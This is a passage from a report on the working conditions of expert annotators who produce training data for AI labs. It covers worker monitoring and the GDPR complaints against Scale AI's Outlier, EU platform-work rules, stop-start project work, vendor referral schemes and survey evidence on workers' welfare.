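Vendors face fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in Outlier accounts that sellers open with European phone numbers and identity documents. One seller said he received ten false accounts a day. A reporter posing as a buyer paid another seller $70 for access to an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. If a vendor told every suspended user exactly how it had detected a false account, sellers could learn to avoid detection.

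A vendor can explain a suspension without revealing its detection methods. It could tell a suspended physician that it thinks someone else used her account on 3 November, and ask her to show that she was working that day. An honest expert could then respond, while someone who had sold their account would learn little about how to avoid detection. If the vendor gives no reason, the physician can't correct a mistake, and her colleagues can't tell which behaviour to avoid.

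### What vendors record

A vendor needs bank details, tax forms and proof of qualifications to hire someone. TELUS Digital, which also sells annotation services, lists these among the data it collects about contributors, along with performance reviews, evaluation data and recordings of AI-assisted skills interviews.

Meridial's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to record a worker's full screen during work, including every visible application, and to show an indicator while recording. The company may also use the camera to collect facial geometry and eye-tracking data to confirm who is working and that they are present. It says the monitoring is for checking quality and preventing fraud.

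Outlier has a separate notice for the screen monitoring that some of its projects require. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the version of 19 August 2026. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. Screenshots can include private messages or information about other people. Scale AI says it deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it is investigating something, and may keep video for 90 days. It also says the tool can't use the camera or microphone, or record keystrokes that don't appear on the screen. Automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld payment, in severe cases because of a single screenshot.

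Outside companies may also receive workers' data. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace-monitoring tools, none of them specific to AI training. All nine shared details that identified the worker, such as a name or email address. The team counted 121 instances of this sharing, and the recipients included Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

No study seems to have measured whether monitoring makes experts quit. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of monitored workers in other jobs. Monitoring increased workers' stress, and there was no evidence that it improved their performance. Workers had more favourable attitudes where the monitoring was more open and less invasive. Monitoring also has some benefits for experts, since hourly pay depends on records of their time and screenshots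 could support them in a dispute.

### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. Two went to the regulator in Austria, and one each went to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo explains that one national regulator usually leads such a case when the company has a main office in the EU. Scale AI has no main office there, so each worker complained in the country where they live and work.

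The complaints draw on the same DiPLab and Reversing.Works investigation, published on 15 October, and concern three matters.

noyb alleges that advertising and analytics tools ran on workers' devices while they used Outlier. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes two of the filings. In the Dutch case, a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. In the French case, noyb alleges that the tool Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing and made network requests every few seconds. Popular AI reports that, according to researchers, such records could be used to replay a whole work session. The investigation counted 16 tracking tools, while Reuters reported as many as 19 in the filings it reviewed. Carrer says some of the data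 reached AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

**Identity checks.** Workers allegedly had to prove their identity repeatedly through the company Persona, with pictures of official documents and video of their faces. Scale AI has a reason to check who is working because people buy and sell accounts, so the dispute is about how often it may check and how much it may collect.

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the company must normally respond within a month. noyb says four workers asked and received no answer. This should be the easiest allegation to test, because it depends on dates and correspondence.

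Scale AI rejected the complaints the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. According to EconoTimes, the company said the practices are meant to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. The company also said that contributors switch on the screen-recording tool themselves, and that it does not sell their personal data or use it to train customers' models.

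Scale AI discloses a good deal in its *Privacy Policy*, which covers Outlier. The company accepts that it is the "controller" where that term applies, which makes it legally responsible for why and how it uses the data. Popular AI found that the March 2026 version mentions facial measurements and sharing personal information with social-media and advertising networks for marketing. Scale AI may keep identity-verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the company.

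Data collection may still be unlawful even if it is disclosed. Consent has to be freely given, and workers who must agree before they can earn money may have little choice. For screen monitoring, Scale AI relies instead on its "legitimate interests", which regulators have to weigh against workers' rights. Contributors who refuse can stay on Outlier but can't do paid work on projects that require the monitoring. The legitimate interests argument doesn't cover the web trackers, which are separate tools, and the promise about keystrokes doesn't address the allegation about Fullstory.

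By early November no regulator had ruled, and EconoTimes could give no date for a decision. noyb has asked the regulators to consider fines. The legal maximum for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four per cent of Scale AI's 2024 revenue of about $870 million would be about $35 million.

### European and international rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, deals more directly with removal and scoring. It covers companies that organise paid work through a digital platform and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It applies wherever the company is based, if the people doing the work are in the EU. The directive's rules on automated systems protect self-employed people as well as employees.

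Under the directive, a platform must tell people which automated systems it uses, what those systems monitor, and which factors count most in decisions such as who gets a task. It must also disclose its grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks.

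If Outlier suspended a physician in Vienna on the basis of one screenshot, a person would have to make that decision and explain it in writing. Outlier would also have to give written reasons for refusing to pay her. The worker in India would have none of these protections, because the work took place outside the EU.

The directive also limits what platforms can record. They may not process workers' private conversations, use data about their emotional state, or collect data while they are neither working nor offering to work. Platforms also may not identify someone by comparing their face with a database of many people. They can still check that a face matches the account holder's own document, so this ban would not end checks like those Outlier runs through Persona.

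A separate part of the directive concerns misclassification. If the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs the worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. The deadline matters to individual experts because, under settled EU Court of Justice case law, a worker can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that missed the deadline, she has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law, which already offer some protection. In April 2023, for example, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain to several drivers how it had decided to deactivate their accounts.

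A worldwide standard would take longer to have any effect. Governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards at the yearly conference of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. In June 2025 they decided to prepare a binding convention on platform work and a non-binding recommendation, with a final discussion scheduled for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States has ratified 14 of the roughly 190 conventions, so American experts are unlikely to gain new rights this way soon.

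## Project variety and the supply of work

Even an expert who has all the information she wants about a project may leave because it bores her or because it ends. Vendors can address both problems by offering more projects, which can provide variety or continuity. For variety, a physician might write exam questions one week and check a chatbot's medical advice the next, while for continuity she might get the same kind of task every week without a gap.

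Variety could keep expert annotators by making the work less dull and teaching them something. A lawyer who has graded other people's rubrics, for instance, will probably write better ones. A steady supply of work gives annotators an income they can plan around, which matters most for those with no other income. The CWA report on American data workers lists waiting for work and dead-end jobs among their complaints.

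A vendor that offers varied projects may not offer steady work, and vice versa. Katie Williams, a video editor, had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months when she spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism. Katya had at least three projects at Mercor and never knew how long each would last.

### How Katya's projects stopped and started

Josh Dzieza reported Katya's case in The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026, and *你可能會是下個目標* ("You could be the next target") reprints the English text. Her first project paused two days after she joined. A few days later, a supervisor told everyone on the project that it was over.

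Katya accepted the Sunday-evening offer that followed and worked until she couldn't stay awake. The task was to judge conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising English. There wasn't enough work for everyone. When a manager announced on Slack that tasks would arrive in half an hour, everyone dropped what they were doing to get some before they ran out. Katya began leaving the dinner table whenever Slack made a sound.

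Her third project was much like the first, but she also had to find requests that the model got wrong, in the same time per task and for $8 an hour less. Later, when her main project had been on hold for weeks, she decided not to work on Nova at $16 an hour and applied to a coffee shop, where she would at least know her hours from week to week. Then she got a phone alert that one of her projects had resumed.

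If the coffee shop had hired her, Mercor could have recorded that she quit. But she had liked the tasks and the pay on her first project, and she might have stayed if that work had been steady.

Other experts told Dzieza similar stories. Chris, the television writer, described work that stopped suddenly, followed by months of silence. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, heard for five weeks that a project was about to start. But Dzieza also found a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

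### Why work arrives in bursts

The stoppages result from the way laboratories buy data. A laboratory that finds its model is weak at chemistry, for example, orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists to produce a first batch. Once they have produced it, the vendor pauses the project while the laboratory finds out how the batch affects the model.

The laboratory may next want something slightly different, such as organic chemistry only, and chemists without that background lose their places on the project. New instructions can also make each task take longer for the chemists who remain, which makes the vendor's original cost estimate too low. People in the industry told Dzieza that vendors then cut pay or press people to work faster. After another batch, the laboratory may pause again, decide that it has enough data or give the order to a rival vendor.

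Vendors themselves often learn of these changes late. Some laboratories don't yet know exactly what data they need, and others are comparing prices. A senior employee of a large data company said that a purchase can fall through after the vendor has trained a thousand people for it.

One contractor told Business Insider that Musen, the Meta project, often stopped and restarted to accommodate people in different time zones.

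Vendors also recruit more people than a project needs, because an idle contractor costs them nothing and a large pool finishes a batch quickly. In an invented example, a client orders 2,000 hours of chemistry work at $90 an hour, and each chemist must first complete eight unpaid hours of training.

| Chemists recruited | Paid hours each | Earnings each | Effective hourly rate | Unpaid hours in total |
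|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | $1,800 | $64 | 800 |
| 400 | 5 | $450 | $35 | 3,200 |

The vendor pays $180,000 either way. With 400 chemists it could deliver within a day or two, but each would earn a quarter as much. The lower earnings give a chemist in the larger group more reason to leave, and her departure matters less to the vendor because hundreds of trained people can replace her.

Demand for a skill can also fall once models have learned it. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had worked steadily for a year, writing rubrics for questions that a model could not answer. Late in 2025, the model began to find the right papers for any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. When he spoke to Dzieza, he had been out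 of work for five months, and the only openings he saw were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

More projects in linguistics would not have helped him for long if models were improving at all of them. He needed work that required a different skill. A chemist whom Dzieza interviewed had found such work at various times, demonstrating poker and singing.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project-based work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Her description of the contract is fair, but Mercor itself had told Musen's contractors to expect longer work.

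Scale AI gave a similar explanation, a "shift in business strategy", when it dropped more than 1,000 contractors on a single Monday. Ettinger reports in the Daily Dot that some lost their connection while typing. The company said the cut affected only contractors on project-based work, who received severance pay.

Experts on DataAnnotation may not be able to tell whether work has paused or the company has removed them. According to Dzieza, the company often removes people without telling them, and they log in to find no tasks. Some experts may therefore wait for work that will never come, while others may give up during an ordinary pause because they assume they have been removed.

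### Does variety reduce boredom?

The closest experiments tested short breaks in online task work rather than a change of project. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2013), Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers at least an hour of tasks and let them stop at any time. Workers rated Wikipedia articles, decided whether to merge database entries, or identified the subjects of images with quick yes-or-no answers.

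A third of the workers on each task had no breaks. Another third occasionally saw a comic, and the rest could play a game in which they gambled part of their earnings at fair odds. The researchers kept pay equal across the groups. Assuming they modelled the logarithm of the number of tasks, as is usual with this method, their regression results imply roughly the following averages.

| Task | Tasks per worker, no breaks | With the game | With the comic |
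|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Merging database entries | 13 | 17 | 36 |
| Identifying images | 48 | 22 | 71 |

Both kinds of break clearly kept people rating articles for longer, and the comic did the same for people merging entries. On images, the game seems to have made people quit sooner, perhaps because it interrupted quick work that took little effort. The other two differences could be due to chance. Each group had only 30 people, so even the clear effects may be much smaller than they look.

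The same four researchers tested the idea again in *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015). The main results below come from *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's notes on the paper. About every ten minutes, workers got a diversion, either a dice game or part of a continuing story. On the Wikipedia task, both diversions raised retention by 20 per cent. When workers merged entries, the story had a similar effect on retention and the game had none. On images, the diversions lowered retention at first and raised it later. They did not affect accuracy on any task.

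The 20 per cent gain is much smaller than the threefold and fivefold increases in the first experiment, and is probably a safer guide. But both experiments measured how long people kept doing repetitive tasks, not whether they returned for another project. A legal task that takes several hours already mixes reading, writing and argument, so a lawyer may need diversions less.

De Groot and Gadiraju (2024) tested another remedy for monotony by giving online workers customisable avatars that changed as the workers progressed through a batch of tasks. In an experiment with 680 people, they found that such avatars can increase retention. No study seems to have followed expert annotators as they switched between kinds of work.

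Bored workers don't necessarily make more mistakes. *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011) tested whether online workers became careless as they did more tasks. Those who did more were slightly more accurate, though the number of tasks explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), online workers marked the names of diseases in medical texts. Those who completed more than ten texts averaged 0.767 out of 1 for accuracy, and those who completed at least a hundred averaged 0.791.

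Accurate workers may have stayed longer, so neither result proves that repetition improves accuracy. But a vendor that offers new kinds of work only after quality falls may lose bored workers before then.

### Does variety help people learn?

A much larger study of variety covers ordinary employees. In *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, Staats and Gino (2012) analysed two and a half years of records from Shinsei, a Japanese bank where staff processed home loan applications. The work had 17 stages, such as typing in part of a form or requesting a credit report, and a task took less than three minutes on average.

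A computer assigned the tasks and moved people to another stage when work piled up there. If managers had given the most varied work to their best people, variety would have looked more useful than it was. After excluding managers and very short-term staff, Staats and Gino had data on 598,393 tasks done by 111 people.

Within a single day, people worked faster when they repeated one kind of task. Staats and Gino calculated that the last of 100 tasks in a day would take 3.7 per cent less time than average if all were of one kind, and 2.3 per cent less if they were divided equally among four kinds. Over a longer period the advantage reversed, and after 10,000 tasks, or about 100 working days, someone who had divided her time among four kinds would be 23 per cent faster than someone who had done only one.

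Part of the gain came from practice at switching. People were slower just after a change of task, but they lost less time as they gained experience with switching, at least up to a point. Staats and Gino recommend keeping people on one kind of task during a day and varying it across days. For tasks that take five hours or more, they suggest that a week might replace the day as the unit. A lawyer who spends that long on each rubric might therefore do better to change projects weekly rather than daily.

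The 23 per cent figure comes from a statistical model rather than a comparison of two actual groups, and it measures speed, not whether people stayed. Staats and Gino also distinguish these routine tasks from knowledge work such as science or surgery.

Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* explains that concerns about Gino's research later led a group of her co-authors to start Many Co-Authors, which collects information on the source of the data in her joint articles. The bank's computer system recorded the data for this article.

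Software maintenance is closer to expert annotation, since fixing a single fault can take days. *A Matter of Balance* (Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan, 2009) studied 88 people who did 5,711 maintenance tasks for an offshore support operation. Specialisation made them more productive, and too much variety could hinder learning. If annotation is similar, an expert may learn more from two related projects than from one, but less if she has to start a new project every week.

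### What it costs to start another project

Each new project brings instructions to read and often unpaid training, which lowers the effective hourly rate. This can happen even when the task is familiar. The Nova project was the same job as Musen, but it had only two Slack channels left and no team leads to answer questions. Lindsay, a graphic designer who had worked on Musen, told Dzieza that contractors filled Nova's channels with questions, including whether they had to repeat assessments they had already done.

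Early work is also slower and may be less accurate. The bank's staff needed only a few tasks to get used to a change, but a lawyer who moves to a new transaction has to read another set of contracts. Time limits can make the first weeks harder. A retail specialist told Dzieza that her target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. Someone who joined then would have to meet the shortest limit without the practice her colleagues had gained under the longer ones.

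Despite these drawbacks, many experts protect themselves against a stoppage by signing up with Handshake AI, micro1 or Alignerr while they wait for work from Mercor. But places are scarce. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that confidentiality agreements also stop people from using their experience to get better terms, because they can't prove what they have done.

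### One project or two

Whether a second project is worth learning depends mainly on how likely the first is to stop, and for how long. In an invented example, a chemist works 20 hours a week at $90 an hour, earning $1,800 a week. There is a 50 per cent chance that her client will pause the project for four weeks during the next three months. If that is her only project, she earns nothing during the pause.

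She could instead alternate weekly between this project and another. Learning the second costs her $1,080, because it takes 12 hours that she could have spent on paid work. Eight of those hours go on unpaid training and four on slower work and rereading instructions. If the first project pauses, there is an 80 per cent chance that the second is still running and can give her all 20 hours.

The income she can expect to protect is

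chance of a pause × chance that the second project is running × length of the pause × weekly pay,

which comes to 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 × $1,800 = $2,880. After subtracting the cost of learning, she is $1,800 better off on average. She would break even if the pause lasted a week and a half.

| Change to the example | Income protected | Cost of learning | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,880 | $1,080 | +$1,800 |
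| The pause lasts one week | $720 | $1,080 | −$360 |
| The chance of a pause is 10 per cent | $576 | $1,080 | −$504 |
| The second project is running in only 10 per cent of pauses | $360 | $1,080 | −$720 |
| The second project can give her only 5 hours a week | $720 | $1,080 | −$360 |
| Learning takes 30 hours instead of 12 | $2,880 | $2,700 | +$180 |

Two projects for the same client are likely to pause together. An expert often can't tell whether her projects share a client, because vendors use code names and two vendors may be working for the same laboratory. Over-recruitment also weakens the protection a second project gives, since a project with hundreds more chemists than it needs may offer her only a few hours of work a week.

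If the client cancels the first project instead of pausing it, she will have to learn another one anyway, so starting early brings that cost forward but adds little to it. The averages also leave out the value of a steady income. Someone with rent to pay may prefer a certain loss of $1,080 to a 50% chance of losing $7,200, even when the second project gains her nothing on average.

A vendor could encourage rotation by paying $720 for the eight hours of training. If replacing the chemist would cost $3,000, as in the earlier example, the payment pays off when the second project lowers the chance of losing her by more than 24 percentage points. If enough chemists are waiting for work that a replacement costs only $900, the chance would have to fall by more than 80 points.

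## Referral networks

A chemist who wants a second project may hear of one from a friend who already works on it. Several vendors pay for these referrals, and some also pay people who refer experts they have never met.

### What vendors pay for a referral

Each referrer gets a personal link, and the vendor credits them with new people who apply through it. Mercor pays the referrer a share of whatever the newcomer earns, while micro1's *Refer your network to help build the future of AI* offers a fixed sum that depends on the job. Terac also pays experts for project work, and the limit per person in its *Referral Program Policy* is usually higher than Mercor's. Handshake AI and Alignerr accept referrals only from people who have already joined.

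| Vendor | Who may refer | What the referrer earns | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | anyone except its full-time employees | 20 per cent of the newcomer's earnings, up to four times their hourly rate | from the first billable hours |
| Handshake AI | contractors with an active account | 10 per cent of the newcomer's hourly rate, for up to 40 hours | after 10 paid hours, within six months |
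| Terac | anyone with an account | usually 20 per cent of pay for approved work, up to $1,000 | each time Terac pays the newcomer |
| micro1 | anyone, including recruiters | a fixed sum of up to $3,000 | after 10 approved hours |
| Alignerr | people who have finished their own onboarding | two bonuses, which vary by country | one when the newcomer finishes onboarding, one after 10 hours of work |

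Suppose the chemist refers a former colleague who earns $90 an hour. Mercor would pay her $18 for each hour he works, up to a limit of $360, which she would reach after 20 hours. Handshake AI would pay her $9 an hour and reach the same limit after 40 hours. micro1's largest bonus, $3,000, would be more than three times the $900 her colleague had earned by the time she qualified for it, though micro1 may well reserve that bonus for better-paid roles.

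The vendors' documents are sometimes inconsistent. One line on micro1's page requires 20 hours of work instead of 10, but its help article, *Referral program*, confirms that the requirement is 10. Mercor's policy page excludes jobs that pay a lump sum, while its *Referral Terms and Conditions* counts one-time payments towards the commission.

### Advertisements by recruiters and job boards

These payments make it profitable to advertise jobs to strangers. Mercor credits each referrer with at most 100 new people in any 30 days. If a referrer reached that limit and five of those people each worked 20 hours at $90 an hour, the referrer would earn $1,800, as much as the chemist makes in 20 hours of annotation.

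Mercor lets referrers buy job advertisements on LinkedIn, as long as they don't name Mercor or claim to represent it. Katya came to Mercor through a LinkedIn post of this kind from Crossing Hurdles, which may have earned a commission. The rule stops referrers from impersonating Mercor, but it also means applicants can't tell from the advertisement who is hiring.

micro1 supplies ready-made posts for people who want to promote its jobs to an audience. aigigjobs, a job site, tells readers that referring a few people a month to micro1 "can match or exceed your task earnings". Terac signs agreements with businesses that act as referral partners. They can see an applicant's email address and how many tasks she has completed, which an ordinary referrer can't.

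Even experts referred by a LinkedIn contact may barely know the referrer. Referrers can upload their list of connections to Mercor, whose software picks out people who match open roles. If the referrer agrees, Mercor invites them in the referrer's name. Experts who don't recognise their referrer can object, and the referrer then has five business days to produce evidence that the two had been in touch.

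### Why a referred expert might stay longer

A referral from someone who knows both the expert and the work could raise retention in three ways.

A referrer may know things about a candidate that a 20-minute AI interview could miss. The chemist, for example, may know that her former colleague is patient and enjoys writing difficult questions. If those traits are why he stays, he should also outlast other recruits on a project she has never seen, even at another vendor. Referred recruits should have a larger advantage when the referrer knows them well, and a smaller one if a high bonus tempts her to recommend people she has doubts about.

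An annotator can warn the people she refers that projects pause and that training may be unpaid. Those who would hate that won't apply, and those who do apply are less likely to leave in disappointment. This effect on retention should appear mainly in the first weeks, and only on work that she can describe. A vendor could achieve much the same by describing the work honestly to every applicant.

Referred annotators and their referrers can help each other with new instructions and make solitary work more sociable. If this support helps keep people in the work, a referred annotator should be more likely to stay while the referrer is there, and that advantage should fade if the referrer leaves. The referrer should also become more likely to stay once the new annotator joins.

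A stranger who answers a recruiter's advertisement gets little of the benefit of a friend's recommendation. If a vendor counts everyone who arrives through a link as referred, including these strangers, it will probably underestimate how much a friend's recommendation helps.

### Evidence from employees and freelancers

*The value of hiring through employee referrals*, by Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, used personnel records from nine large companies in trucking, call centres and high technology. Referred workers had similar skills to other workers and, on most measures, similar productivity. But *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?*, by Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2022), reports that referred workers in the trucking and call-centre companies were 10 to 11 per cent less likely to leave. We can't tell from these comparisons which of the three explanations is right.

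The economists Amanda Pallais and Emily Sands designed experiments to separate them. They hired freelancers on oDesk (now Upwork) and invited them to refer others. They then hired the people referred and a random sample of other applicants. *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes three experiments with 1,266 people in total.

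In one experiment, Pallais and Sands offered the newcomers a different job under another company's name and did not contact their referrers. The 173 referred and 92 non-referred workers who accepted had to visit three Twitter feeds a day and answer questions about them. Referred workers again did better and were less likely to drop out, although the two groups' CVs looked similar. During the research, referred workers were about 11 percentage points more likely to submit their work on time and 20 points more likely to continue the job.

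The referrers had not described this job or recommended anyone for it, so the result is good evidence that they knew something useful about the people they had chosen. A recruiter who posts a link for strangers lacks both of the traits that J-PAL found in the most informative referrers, who were high-performing workers and people with strong ties to the newcomer.

Pallais and Sands also tested whether newcomers work harder to protect the referrer's reputation. Some referrers received daily reports on their referrals and heard that a promotion might depend on the results. This had no detectable effect on the newcomers' performance.

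For the remaining experiment, they hired 282 new referrers, one worker referred by each, and 94 other workers to write slogans in pairs. Everyone changed partners between rounds. Referred workers did much better when paired with their own referrer than with somebody else's, which supports the idea that referrers and the workers they refer help each other. But the task favored people who already worked well together, whereas an expert often writes a rubric alone.

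### An experiment in 238 supermarkets

Friebel and colleagues measured how a referral scheme affects everyone at a company, including people who refer nobody. They worked with a grocery chain in Eastern Europe where about 60 per cent of staff left each year. For 13 months, each of the chain's 238 shops followed one of five randomly assigned policies. Some had no scheme, some invited staff to refer friends but paid no bonus, and the rest offered €50, €90 or €120 per referral. The highest bonus was about 40 per cent of a cashier's monthly take-home pay.

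The chain paid €15 of any bonus when it hired the friend, and the rest only if both people stayed five months.

| Scheme | Departures among all staff, compared with shops without a scheme | Departures among referred recruits, compared with other recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation only | 15 per cent lower | nobody made a referral |
| €50 | 7 per cent lower | 85 per cent lower |
| €90 | 25 per cent lower | 40 per cent lower |
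| €120 | 13 per cent lower | 35 per cent lower |

Larger bonuses brought in more people, but those people had a smaller advantage in retention. We would expect this if referrers know who suits the work but lower their standards for a larger bonus. Staff made only 88 referrals, fewer than 30 of them under the €50 scheme, so the 85 per cent figure is imprecise.

Overall, referred recruits were 45 per cent less likely to leave in any given month. The gap was 48 per cent in the first five months and 28 per cent afterwards, though the later gap could be due to chance. Referred recruits may have stayed early on because they knew what to expect, or because they wanted their friend to receive the bonus. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but there was no rush to leave once the five months were over.

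Departures fell by about 15 per cent across all shops with a referral scheme, although referrals made up only about 2.5 per cent of their new recruits. Retention improved just as much in shops where nobody referred anyone. Friebel and colleagues estimate that referrals account for only 5 per cent of the effect. Departures fell by 19 per cent among people who already worked there when the scheme began and by 11 per cent among new recruits.

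To find out why, the researchers told 222 shop managers and 113 cashiers about the result and asked them to choose the most likely explanation. Two-thirds of the managers and half of the cashiers said staff felt respected because the company had involved them in hiring, or liked having some say in who they worked with. Their answers are opinions about a result they had just heard, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment. The larger bonuses also did not consistently improve retention across all staff, which makes it less likely that people stayed mainly in the hope of earning one.

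If experts responded like the grocery staff, a vendor that loses 25 per cent of them each month would instead lose about 21 per cent. At a replacement cost of $3,000, it would save roughly $110 per position each month, and an invitation costs very little. But the chain hired 97 per cent of the people its staff referred, compared with about 20 per cent of other applicants, while micro1 promises referred candidates no such preference. Because micro1 also lets anyone on the internet refer candidates, an expert is unlikely to feel specially trusted by the offer.

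None of these studies covers expert annotators, and the vendors' referral pages give no retention figures. Mercor tells referrers that people they have worked with directly are "far more likely to succeed" than strangers, but it publishes no data to support this. Mercor could test this by comparing how long friends, recruits from advertisements and unreferred experts keep accepting work.

### How online workers help one another

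Many people pass work on to others without earning a commission. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) studied low-paid online task workers on four platforms, including Mechanical Turk and a similar site run by Microsoft. They collected 1,364 survey responses and interviewed 118 workers in India, often at home, where the researchers could watch them work.

Workers helped friends open accounts, avoid scams and get paid. They used phone calls, Facebook and online forums to tell each other about good tasks and reliable buyers. Some also did the tasks together. Gray and colleagues argue that a friend's help with opening an account is partly a sign that the site can be trusted, since workers must hand over financial details to open one. Katya had no friend to help her in this way when she took Mercor's interview page for a scam.

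The researchers found some interviewees through forums and other workers, so their sample probably included more well-connected people than a random sample would have. They also did not measure whether workers with contacts stayed longer.

Referral networks could help or hurt a vendor's retention of experts. An expert may stay because a colleague explained a confusing rubric, or leave after hearing that another vendor pays $20 more. Confidentiality agreements limit what experts can tell each other about a project, but a chemist can still say whether a company paid her on time.

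### A narrower pool and less independent ratings

People tend to refer others like themselves, as the grocery staff did. If a vendor builds a legal team from the friends of one New York lawyer, the members may be good colleagues but have all learned to draft contracts at the same few firms. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, lists nepotism and harm to under-represented minorities among the possible drawbacks.

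Some people also refer a friend to return a favour. Witte (2018), in *Job Referrals and Strategic Network Formation*, found this in an experiment in Addis Ababa, where such referrals lowered productivity and kept less connected people out of work.

A company can widen its pool of candidates by choosing which workers it asks for referrals. Srivastava tested this at an Indian manufacturer by giving lower-caste workers a larger share of the invitations to refer. Their share of jobs rose by 15 percentage points, and monthly turnover fell by 4 percentage points, or 41 per cent. A vendor could likewise invite referrals from experts in countries or specialities where it has few people.

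Similar backgrounds can also make ratings less reliable. Suppose three lawyers judge an answer, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time. If they trained together and always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 90 per cent of the time, but their perfect agreement will make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

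Friends could also agree on their answers in advance or approve each other's poor work. None of these studies measured collusion among referred raters. A vendor already knows who referred whom, so it can easily reduce the risk by not assigning those pairs to rate the same answer or review each other's rubrics.

### How the timing of the payment changes the incentive

A commission can reward a referrer for bringing in more people than there is work for, which adds to vendors' existing over-recruitment. In the earlier project, 100 chemists share 2,000 hours of work at $90 an hour. If one of them brings in ten more, each person's share falls from 20 hours to about 18. The referrer loses $164 in wages but gains about $3,270 in commission on Mercor's terms. The other 99 chemists, who receive no commission, lose about $16,200 between them.

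When a company pays a referral bonus only after the newcomer has worked for some time, the referrer earns nothing for people who never get a task or who quit right away. This gives the referrer a reason to ask whether a friend will like the work and whether there is enough of it. The table shows what the referrer would earn if the newcomer's rate were $90 an hour.

| Vendor | Newcomer works 5 hours | 20 hours | 60 hours |
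|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $90 | $360 | $360 |
| Handshake AI | nothing | $180 | $360 |
| Terac | $90 | $360 | $1,000 |
| micro1 | nothing | the full fixed sum | the same |

At eleven hours a week, a newcomer would reach Mercor's limit in less than two weeks. After that, the referrer gains nothing if the newcomer stays. Reaching Terac's limit would take about five weeks, far less than the grocery chain's five months. The referrer's reward depends somewhat on the quality of the newcomer's work, because micro1 and Handshake AI count only approved work, and Terac can take back a commission if a reviewer later rejects a one-off job that Terac had approved.

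A longer condition would bring the referrer's interest closer to the vendor's, but it would also make her payment depend on the client. If the client cancelled the project in the third week, she could lose the bonus even though her friend wanted to continue. A vendor could avoid this by paying part of the commission when the newcomer accepts a second project, and by extending the deadline if it has no work to offer. Handshake AI's six-month limit keeps running even when the company can't find the newcomer a project.

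## What is known about experts' welfare

Hardly any researchers have asked experts how annotation affects their lives. Most studies of welfare in human-data work cover general raters, who judge search results or chatbot answers for low hourly pay, or content moderators, who check websites for violent and abusive material. Referrals are indirect evidence about experts, since someone who refers a friend to a project presumably thinks the work is bearable.

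An expert's welfare depends on her financial security, working hours and sleep, stress, exposure to disturbing material, control over how she works, respect from managers, and any unease about training a system that may replace her profession. An expert may do well on some of these and badly on others. A screenwriter may earn more than she did in her last job but sleep less, and a physician with a secure salary may resent being corrected by someone with no medical training.

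### A survey of American data workers

The most detailed figures come from the CWA and TechEquity, which surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. Most respondents were general raters, and about a fifth were independent contractors. The most common employers were Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
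|---|---|
| Often worry about meeting their financial obligations | 63 per cent |
| Rely on public assistance, mainly for food or health care | 25 per cent |
| Spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66 per cent |
| Have had a suspension | 31 per cent |
| Find the standards for keeping the job completely clear | 14 per cent |
| Get no mental health support from their employer | 62 per cent |
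| Believe they are training AI to replace their own job | 36 per cent |

Median pay was $15 an hour, and the median paid week was 29 hours. Only 30 per cent were paid while they waited for tasks. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would have earned less than $12 an hour.

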